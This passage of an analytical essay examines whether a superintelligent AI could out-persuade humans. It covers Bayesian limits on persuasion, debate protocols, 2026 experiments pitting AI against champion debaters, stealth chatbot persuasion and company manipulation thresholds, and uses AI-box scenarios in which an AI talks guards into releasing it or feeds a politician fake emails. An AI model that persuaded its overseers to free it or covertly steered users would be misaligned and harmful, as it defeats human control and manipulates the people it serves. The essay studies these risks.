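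Something like this happens to real mathematicians. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof that the axiom of choice lets you divide a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning of this strange consequence may make someone doubt the axiom, even though the axiom always implied it.

Sam Eisenstat later designed a mathematician who resists the trick, as Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. She assumes that a random process generates the statements she hears by drawing them one at a time from a fixed distribution and skipping any that contradict earlier ones. Until something settles X, the process always has some chance of announcing X next, so her probability for X can never fall below that chance. Similarly, the chance that it will announce the opposite limits how high her probability can go. These limits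 stop anyone from pushing her arbitrarily far, but they may be very wide. If X has a one in a billion chance of coming next, her probability for X could still fall nearly that low.

Eisenstat's mathematician is safer because she has a theory of where her information comes from, which the listener in the coin example also needed. But her theory is that nature picks the statements at random, which would be false if a superintelligence were picking them.

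Some arguments contain a mistake that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with large numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may take far longer to find. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows from the quick test that at least one of these assertions is false, but can't tell which.

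If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a listener who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. She may do better to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be right. If she is 99.9% sure of each step, and the steps could fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 are right is about 37%. Many people are too impressed by a long argument in which every step looks fine.

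Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that uses this idea. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent only has to say how probable each claim is, without finding the mistake. The first AI must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the opponent wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can, on average, withstand a dishonest argument with computing effort comparable to the other side's.

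This protection also rules out some correct arguments whose conclusions depend delicately on many uncertain steps. It requires an opponent about as powerful as the persuader, which a person alone with a superintelligence doesn't have.

### A mind that nothing persuades

If a listener's prior for a claim is zero, she can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still no evidence will ever persuade her of it. So at least one possible mind is immune to every argument on a given subject.

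In his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind rejects it. A mind is a physical system, and if one system agrees with an argument, someone could in principle build another that disagrees. He imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build a copy with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts.

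Less peculiar minds can also disagree. Two people draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other puts the chance at 2/7. Both could be following Bayes' rule from different priors about the barrel, although the second person's prior seems less reasonable.

This is no reason to doubt superpersuasion, because the minds that resist a given argument may be nothing like human minds. Humans are a tiny and very similar group among all the minds that could exist. Yudkowsky himself allows that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human.

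A persuader also doesn't need an argument that works on everyone. Even if every argument has some mind that rejects it, every human could still have an argument that would persuade them, just as every lock may have a key even though no key opens every lock. The essay doesn't show that such an argument exists for every human, either. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who hoped that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the true morality by itself, and his conclusion is about AIs, not gatekeepers.

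Deciding never to change one's mind also leads to mistakes. A judge who ignores all evidence can't be manipulated, but she acquits every guilty defendant. A gatekeeper who assigns zero probability to an AI being safe will keep a dangerous one in its box, but also a safe one that could cure cancer.

### Convincing philosophy with no answer key

The persuaders considered so far have wanted something from their listeners. A well-meaning superintelligence could also do harm if it came to believe a mistaken view in moral philosophy and convinced nearly everyone else of it.

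To use Bayes' rule on an argument, a listener needs some idea of how often an equally convincing argument would turn up for a false conclusion. In a criminal case, she can get this from experience, because later evidence sometimes shows that an earlier verdict was wrong. Moral philosophy has no agreed test of this kind. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is good to create additional happy people, for example, and no experiment will settle it. If a superintelligence could make an equally convincing case for either answer, then the fact that its case is convincing should not move anyone at all. (A confident believer in AI catastrophe who loses a debate to one is in a similar position.)

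Ordinary training could make the problem worse. An obvious way to teach an AI philosophy is to have professional philosophers rate its arguments. This rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, including those that exploit mistakes philosophers commonly make. The AI doesn't have to intend to exploit these mistakes, and may find the same arguments convincing itself. Formal proofs would help a little, since a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most disagreement in philosophy is about the premises.

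Suppose a superintelligence gets 70% of difficult moral questions right, and its arguments convince 95% of people whether it is right or wrong. On the other 30% of questions, nearly everyone would accept the wrong answer. Even the best human philosophers presumably make more mistakes, perhaps far more, but none of them convinces 95% of people, so there is usually someone left to argue for the correct view.

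People could ask another AI to argue the opposite side. I expect this to help with careless errors, but less with errors that both AIs learned from the same human judges. The debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed also end with a human judgment about some small claim. That works well if the claim is about which version of a program is running on a server, but less well if it is about whether a life with a certain amount of suffering is worth living, since people may be mistaken about that too.

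Researchers could measure part of the danger by asking an AI to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics or history whose answers are known, then comparing how often each kind of argument persuades people. If the incorrect arguments persuaded people just as often, people would have good reason to give little weight to how convincing the same AI sounds about ethics. It would be more reassuring if the correct arguments persuaded people much more often, but people who can spot a bad argument about history may not be able to spot one about ethics.

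## AI against expert human persuaders in 2026

Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues tested a simpler question, whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports their four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

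In the first three experiments, each listener rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. Software then paired the listener with an AI or a human persuader for a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. After the chat, the listener rated their agreement again. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was an AI or a human.

People's ratings can drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. Some listeners therefore had a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. An effect of 8 points means listeners ended up agreeing 8 points more than comparable listeners who had the control chat.

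### Champions, canvassers and a pound for charity

The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world champion debaters. Before the main trials, 1,154 laypeople competed in a four-round tournament, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy statements that everyone argued about, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

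| Human persuaders | How far they moved listeners (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. The last row of the table compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and shrank by about two points, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

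Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every layperson and debater, and found nobody more persuasive than the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an effect 4 points smaller than the AI's. Within each group, people's underlying ability varied surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. If ability follows a bell curve, even someone five standard deviations above the average elite debater would have been less persuasive than the AI. Perhaps a short text chat gives an exceptional talker little chance to stand out, in which case the trials are weak evidence about the prophets and dictators Scott Alexander had in mind.

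The AI also won over more opponents. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans. A lead of a few points could produce this larger gap, because someone who moves from just below the middle of the scale to just above it presumably counts as a convert.

The fourth experiment measured how much real money people gave to charity. Listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers were at some disadvantage because they had to type and couldn't paste in prepared answers. Still, the AI persuaded people to give money, which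 is better evidence of influence than a rating.

### At human length and speed

The most informative result is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made its messages about as short and slow as theirs. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. For some listeners in the second experiment, the AI instead wrote about 55 words per message and took about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between this slower AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

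People who expect superpersuasion usually credit the AI with several advantages. Mowshowitz, for example, cites speed, knowledge and attention to the listener. The constrained AI had the same knowledge as before and could still attend to every word the listener typed, but it did no better than the best humans. The AI's measured lead apparently came from how much it could write.

The number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than the number of words. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation.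 When the AI had to be brief, they rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

The AI's knowledge may still have helped it, since the constrained AI tied with coached debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours on research and about 7 hours practicing in live conversations, and it had no comparable preparation. The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The 92-second delay also doesn't seem to have given the AI extra time to think, so the experiment didn't test the advantage of Vinge's imagined prisoner, who has ten years to compose one short letter.

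The AI's instructions may also have made it less persuasive. The researchers had told it to persuade by supplying information, and a 50-word limit probably weakens that strategy more than any other. A more capable AI might choose a different strategy for short messages.

The same figures suggest that writing more has rapidly diminishing returns. An unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater about 280, so the AI used nearly seven times as many words to move people about 40% further. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, gained the AI 4.2 points. If every further tripling gained the same amount, the AI would need about 600,000 claims to move the average listener by 50 points, which is more than anyone could read. A superintelligence vastly more persuasive than these models would have to persuade people in a different way.

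### Size, training and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reported earlier experiments comparing possible sources of an AI's persuasiveness. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Talking to the AI shifted people's views 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, so some of its persuasiveness comes from being able to respond.

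Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size, but that OpenAI had further trained in different ways, were 3.5 points apart. This is weak evidence that general intelligence doesn't automatically bring great persuasive power, because computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence and all these models were far from superintelligent.

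Personal details helped even less. Some of the models were given the listener's opinion, their reasons for it, and facts such as their age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. That supports the doubt in *Levels of superpersuasion* that tailoring messages to individuals would make them work much better. But a few survey answers contain far less information than the detailed model of a listener's brain that Oldhand stipulates in Yudkowsky's quiz.

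The researchers also tried a small version of the rehearsal that Mowshowitz imagined. They trained a program on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, an AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This added 2.3 points for the openly available models, and a small model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

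Psychological techniques did surprisingly badly. Telling the AI to give facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (a method of sympathetic listening), made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did. These results give little support to the idea of superpersuasion as an extreme version of Kellhus, who reads faces and plays on feelings, although the AI couldn't see faces in a text chat.

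Averages also hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. About half of the 84 people in this analysis hardly moved, shifting by 4 points on average. The others shifted by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The sample is small, and the statistical method will divide any set of people into groups. But if the pattern holds, an average shift of 13 points could mean that some people changed their minds almost completely while others ignored the AI.

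Moore and colleagues also tested whether an AI can stand in for a human listener, which would be necessary for an AI persuader to rehearse on simulated people. A language model told to play the listener was too easily moved by a crude persuader. They did better with a program that explicitly tracked connected beliefs and updated them after each message. An AI judge rated this program's behavior about as humanlike as real people's. The result is encouraging for rehearsal, but it doesn't show that a persuader could rely on it, because the judge may miss differences that matter for persuasion.

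### Persuading people of falsehoods

The trials offer partial evidence about whether false arguments persuade people as well as true ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

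The comparison isn't a clean test, because the trials didn't assign true claims to some listeners and false ones to others. It also concerns individual claims in arguments about policy, where a false statistic may support a reasonable conclusion. Persuading people of a false conclusion seems harder, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, and an earlier one in which it persuaded people to give them up.

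The danger also varies with the subject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told an AI to manipulate people's choices about things like investments and dietary supplements. It was least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another.

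A warning may help if it is specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain. Before the chat, one group saw only a label identifying the content as AI-generated. Another group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its purpose. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. A superintelligence would presumably not volunteer its instructions, so this protection depends on somebody else knowing what it is trying to do.

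### What remains after the conversation

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* retained 36–42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their own listeners, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

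For some purposes this hardly matters. Someone who opens a box can't undo it by changing their mind months later. But an AI that needed lasting followers would have to keep talking to them.

An AI persuader would also need an opportunity to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, these voters' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate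 that these shifts would change the vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

The secret persuasion was a much smaller dose than "eight weeks" suggests. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention of basic income, and on average they had only two or three conversations that included one. Dividing the effect among the 60% who did see a mention gives about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. (The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which flatters it.)

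The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly reshape a country's opinions while helping people plan holidays. It is less relevant to the AI that serves as a politician's trusted adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, because the politician asks it about politics every day and it never has to raise the subject itself.

### How companies define dangerous persuasion

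AI companies have had to decide how much persuasive power would be dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 framework set four levels and allowed the company to deploy only models that rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a random person. The AIs in the 2026 trials moved listeners more than twice as far as random people did. But the next level required the influence of a "country-wide change agent", which the trials didn't measure, so the scale had no obvious place for an AI that beats champion debaters in a text chat but has never led a movement.

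OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and reserved the strictest tracking for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

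Persuasion arguably doesn't meet OpenAI's last criterion, because a shift in opinion that mostly fades within months is neither instantaneous nor permanent, though an election decided by such a shift can't easily be rerun.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject under the name "harmful manipulation", one of four major risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document describes three levels of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks that monitoring models after release will usually work better than testing them beforehand. The older framework may change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising it, though mainly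 in response to concerns about hacking.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google also calls this threshold exploratory. It doesn't recommend very costly security for such models, partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

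Google's definition is better than OpenAI's old one because it covers behavior and high stakes, not just the quality of a message. The AI in the donation experiment changed behavior systematically, but only a pound was at stake. Google's definition also requires that the change be substantial, which could mean 10 points or 50. Until Google says how large a change it means, reasonable people could disagree about whether a model with given results meets the definition.

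### Can such tests measure superpersuasion at all?

Some people think these experiments don't address the main worry about superpersuasion, which is that an AI could get someone to do what they have firmly decided not to do. Researchers pay strangers to chat about a policy and then find that their average rating has moved. Changing a firm decision might take weeks, and the AI would use whatever it learned along the way. In real disputes, strong persuasion by one side also tends to provoke persuasion by the other. Once a test becomes a standard, companies can train models to do well on it without making them better at the kind of persuasion people fear.

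The trials themselves contain evidence for this objection. If success with investments doesn't predict success with health, success with policy ratings may not predict success with a guard who has sworn to keep a box shut. Hackenburg and colleagues added the donation experiment because, in earlier work, an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were unrelated, and conversations full of information did less to produce political action.

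This objection is weaker than it seems, because a test that can't measure the greatest possible persuasive power can still show that this maximum exceeds some level. OpenAI likewise treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. For years, sceptics suggested that skilled humans might already be about as persuasive as anything could be. The AI of 2025 and 2026 was enough to refute this for text conversations between strangers about policy. Sceptics who reject every test of superhuman persuasion also can't confidently say that today's AI lacks it.

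Researchers could also give AIs and expert humans a harder test, such as spending several weeks trying to persuade people who, like the AI-box gatekeepers, had resolved to refuse and would lose money if they gave in. An opponent could argue the other side. If the AI persuaded no more people than the humans did, its lead in conversations about policy would look much less alarming.

A superintelligence using the same channel with the same kind of listener should do at least as well as these models, so it should move people by at least about 13 points on average. That is far from controlling anyone's actions, and most people who opposed the policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. The trials also don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, because giving away part of an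 unexpected pound hardly goes against a person's interests.

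## How to state the assumptions of a persuasion thought experiment

Google's threshold for harmful manipulation doesn't say how large a change in belief must be to count as substantial. Most imagined cases of superhuman persuasion leave out much more than that. To predict whether a persuader would succeed, we need to know how able it is, what it knows about the listener, what channel it has, who the listener is, how the two are related, what means it may use, and what would count as success. Eight cases from the debate settle some of these and leave others open:

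| Case | Persuader, and what it knows | Channel and means | Listener, and their relationship | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner | A humanlike mind running a million times faster; knowledge open | A limited data link, for years of the prisoner's time; means open | Its masters; their resolve is open | It gets free |
| AI-box games | A human playing an AI; knowledge open | At least two hours of private text chat; may lie, can't offer real bribes | A volunteer, often sure of refusing, who knows a human is typing | The volunteer chooses to release the AI |
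| Last question of Yudkowsky's quiz | A superintelligence with a detailed model of the listener's brain | Talk; length open | Any human; relationship open | Open |
| Caplan's ten words | Any intelligence in the universe; knowledge open | Ten words and no reply | Caplan; relationship open | He takes his own life |
| A leader beyond Muhammad | More persuasive than anyone in history; knowledge open | Open | Whole populations | A greater following; how much greater is open |
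| The rational gatekeeper | Anyone | Any messages; no payments or threats | Follows Bayes' rule and knows how the sender chooses messages | Her probability that the AI is safe reaches 0.9 |
| The politician's AI | Better than humans at every remote job; knows the politician well | A month of advice, reports and emails, some of them fake | A busy politician who has learned to trust it | The politician turns against a longtime adviser |
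| The 2026 trials | Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 | Text chat, typically 14 minutes | Strangers who don't know whether their partner is an AI | A shift on a 100-point scale, or money given |

Almost any two of these cases differ in several ways, so people who picture different ones can argue about superpersuasion without disagreeing about any single case. Even if Caplan is right that ten words would never move him, the politician might still turn against the adviser.

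In the 2026 trials, researchers could change one thing and keep the rest the same. When they limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Comparing Vinge's prisoner with an AI-box game couldn't have shown this effect of the channel, because those two cases also differ in who is talking, who is listening and how long they have.

### Listing the premises

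In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that every thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a picture or a story. He reasons that pure thought can only transform what we already know about the world, and he knows of no reliable way to do this except by argument. We can therefore rewrite any thought experiment as a list of premises, including those the story leaves unstated. We should believe its result only as far as the rewritten argument supports it.

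Vinge's prisoner might look like this:

1. The prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters and can send them messages.
2. The masters read the messages and act on advice that looks helpful.
3. Some piece of advice would look helpful to them and would also, as a side effect, set the prisoner free.
4. The prisoner can find this advice using only what it knows.
5. So the prisoner will get free.

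Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house. He stated the opening premise and left them to supply most of the others. The scenario also assumes that some piece of advice would set the prisoner free. Whether that is true depends on the masters and their building, not on how fast the prisoner thinks.

Norton also collects pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions. One pair is about a helicopter rotor, whose lift equals the mass of air it pushes down each second times the speed of that air. In the first thought experiment, you double the rotor's radius and halve its rate of turning. The rotor now sweeps four times the area and the air moves half as fast, so it pushes down twice as much air per second at half the speed, and the lift stays the same. If you repeat this forever, you seem to arrive at an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still lifts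 the helicopter. The second thought experiment starts with a motionless rotor, which produces no lift at any size. If you keep doubling its radius, you arrive at an infinitely large rotor that lifts nothing.

Imagining an unlimited mind with a tiny channel can cause similar trouble. Suppose that doubling a persuader's intelligence always makes up for halving the length of its message. An infinitely intelligent persuader could then succeed without saying anything, but a persuader who says nothing persuades nobody, however intelligent it is.

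Norton insists that when two thought experiments conflict, we have to find the flaw in the one that failed. Here the flaw is the premise that intelligence can always make up for having fewer words. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to succeed with ten words relies on a milder version of that premise and should say how far they think intelligence can compensate.

Some philosophers reject Norton's theory. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown holds that some thought experiments give us knowledge of nature that doesn't rest on observation. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by Norton's own standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. In *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett uses that name for vivid thought experiments and says, "They're not arguments, they're stories." He thinks they work by making us feel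 that something is obvious.

Even if Brown is right about physics, we probably can't learn much about persuasion without observation, since nobody could work out how stubborn guards are without ever having met people. Dennett may well be right about how these stories affect readers, but people in this debate use them to support conclusions about what a superintelligence could do, so it is fair to ask for the premises. Listing the premises lets critics point to the one they doubt, though it doesn't make the premises true.

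### Why "far smarter" is not enough

These arguments most often assume that the AI is far smarter than we are. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence is not a single scale like loudness. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but this doesn't make it smarter than us in general.

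Kelly's argument exposes a gap in a very natural line of reasoning:

1. A superintelligence would be far smarter than any human.
2. A mind that is far smarter than a human could talk that human into almost anything.
3. So a superintelligence could talk any human into almost anything.

People usually accept the first step because they are thinking of mathematics, engineering and chess, and the second because they are thinking of skill with people. If "far smarter" changes its meaning between the two steps, the conclusion doesn't follow. MIRI acknowledges in its reply to Cegłowski that a lot of "low-grade futurism" makes mistakes of this kind, but says it knows of no example in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was Cegłowski's main target.

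We can sometimes compare two minds without a single scale of intelligence. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, we can say who is better without knowing how the events are scored. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence roughly this way. So "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if nobody can say whether an octopus is smarter than a horse.

Kelly doubts that any mind could be best at everything. He cites an engineer's maxim that you can't optimize every dimension at once, and expects a general-purpose mind to do many things passably and none of them very well. The maxim is most convincing when two designs have the same resources. A mind with a thousand times its rivals' resources could sacrifice some performance in every area and still lead in all of them. And in the experiments that Clark reported under the headline "Superpersuasion", general-purpose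 AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, contrary to Kelly's expectation.

Kevin Kelly has a stronger argument against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything already published, because some of the necessary experiments haven't been done. Similarly, a superintelligence that has never spoken to a particular guard may have to learn from the guard's replies, and a guard who takes a day to answer slows it down no matter how fast it thinks.

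A thought experiment should name the abilities the persuader will use instead of calling it "far smarter". It could stipulate that the AI predicts a stranger's next reply more accurately than any psychologist, recalls any published fact, and never gets tired or angry. Each of these could be true of an AI that still fails to persuade the guard, so stipulating them leaves the outcome open.

If we assume that the AI can persuade anyone, we have already assumed that it can persuade the guard, so the thought experiment leaves nothing to find out. Anyone who doubts that the AI can persuade the guard will doubt the assumption for the same reason. People often make the same mistake less openly, for example by saying that the AI "would know exactly what to say to you", which assumes that something it could say would persuade you.

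### The background that each reader supplies

Kathleen Wilkes, a philosopher who wrote about personal identity, thought that stories remote from real life leave out too much for us to learn anything from them. She was attacking stories in which a person splits into two. She asks how often people split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and how universities would cope if they "doubled in size every few days, or weeks, or years" (Wilkes 1988, quoted in Beck 2016, *Reconsidering a transplant*).

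According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), Wilkes wanted thought experiments to follow the rules of real ones, in which the experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else steady. If a story doesn't fix the background, each reader fills it in differently. Readers then can't tell whether their verdict comes from the change or from details they added. Wilkes thought this explained why readers so often disagree about the same story.

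She also posed a dilemma. If a fantastic story is set in the world as we know it, the laws of nature make it impossible. If it is set in a very different world, "we do not know what we would want to say about anything".

A world that contains a superintelligence probably differs from ours in other ways too, even though nothing in known science prevents a story about a very persuasive machine from taking place in our world. If two people are asked whether a guard would release a superintelligence, one might picture a programmer alone at a terminal in 2002 who has never used a machine that could hold a conversation. The other might picture a guard who has used AI every day since childhood, has read about three earlier escapes, and has another AI checking the chat for tricks. They may give opposite answers because they imagined different situations, yet think they disagree about how clever a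 superintelligence would be.

Simon Beck, who defends thought experiments about personal identity, replies that Wilkes misunderstands their purpose, which is to find out whether we would apply our present concept of a person to an imagined case. We can answer that without knowing what the people in the story would say or how their universities work. This reply doesn't help with persuasion, because someone who asks whether the guard would open the box wants a prediction about the guard, not a decision about how to use the word "persuade". The background therefore matters more here than in the stories Wilkes criticized.

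Beck has two other replies that do help. He points out that an author can stipulate the missing details. The story can be about one person who splits once, since splitting doesn't have to be common or unpredictable, and universities would then be unaffected. The author of a persuasion story can likewise stipulate one AI, one guard, no earlier escapes and no other AIs, but the result then applies only to situations like that one.

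He also argues that thought experiments are much better at refuting theories than at confirming them. One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but a story that fits a theory equally supports every other theory it fits. Beck adds that a sparse description must not hide a deep impossibility. Persuasion stories often fail this condition. If I write a story in which a superintelligence talks a determined guard into opening the box, it won't refute a sceptic who thinks that couldn't happen, because I have assumed that it could. Yudkowsky's games were better evidence against overconfident gatekeepers because real people gave in.

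Wilkes was right, too, that being able to imagine something is a poor guide to whether it is possible. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* gives an example in each direction. We can easily picture a solid iron bar floating on water, but it would sink, because iron is more than seven times as dense as water. We can't imagine what it is like to sense changes in water pressure, yet some fish do sense them. Likewise, a hypnotic AI may be impossible even if we can picture it vividly, or possible even if a sceptic can't picture it at all.

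### Changing one detail at a time

Dennett thought we can test a thought experiment by changing its details. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a forum post about his method, quotes the advice he got from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which was to treat a thought experiment as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs". If the intuition survives these changes, it probably reflects something real about the problem. If it vanishes after a change that shouldn't matter, it came from the details of the story.

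Hofstadter and Dennett identified at least five features of Searle's Chinese room that can be varied, including the size of the system, who is inside it and how fast they work. Hofstadter complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made readers underestimate by many orders of magnitude how much paper the man in the room would need. But he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle objected that this misrepresented the argument. Dennett answered that if such a small change of wording can decide whether a thought experiment works, readers ought to know about it.

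The story of the guard has plenty of knobs:

- **Time.** Give the AI two months in place of two hours.
- **Request.** Have it ask the guard to forward a dull-looking email, not to open the box.
- **Number of guards.** Let it talk to a thousand guards, any one of whom can release it.
- **Speaker.** Replace the AI with ten thousand human experts who have spent ten years preparing and type through a single account.

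Many people who are confident that the guard would hold out for two hours will be less sure about two months, and much less sure about a thousand guards. The answer should depend on the time available and the number of people involved, so someone who says "a superintelligence couldn't talk its way out" has to say how long it gets and how many people it can talk to.

The last change is different because Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as at least as capable as the experts at nearly everything. A reader who expects the AI to succeed and the experts to fail should be able to say what the AI can do that the experts can't. If the reader can't, the expectation probably came from the word "superintelligence".

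Dennett also suggested that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and criticized examples such as cows that give birth to sharks and demons that freeze water by smiling at it. A superintelligence in a text chat is much closer to reality, because the listener, the language and the channel are all ordinary. Each added stipulation, such as a perfect simulation of the guard's brain, makes the scenario less realistic, so it makes sense to add only those necessary for the conclusion.

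Dennett often warned philosophers not to mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. In an essay on artificial intelligence for the journal *Daedalus*, he remarks that thinkers of Hobbes's and Leibniz's time would never have bothered to ask what a million tiny gears could do if they turned millions of times a second. The idea contained no contradiction, but they had no way to take it seriously. He thought "their sense of silliness" held philosophers back as much as logic did. The same sense may be behind a sceptic's failure to imagine any words that would make a guard open the box, and behind a believer's conviction that it's absurd to think the guard could just keep typing "no" to a mind that has solved physics.

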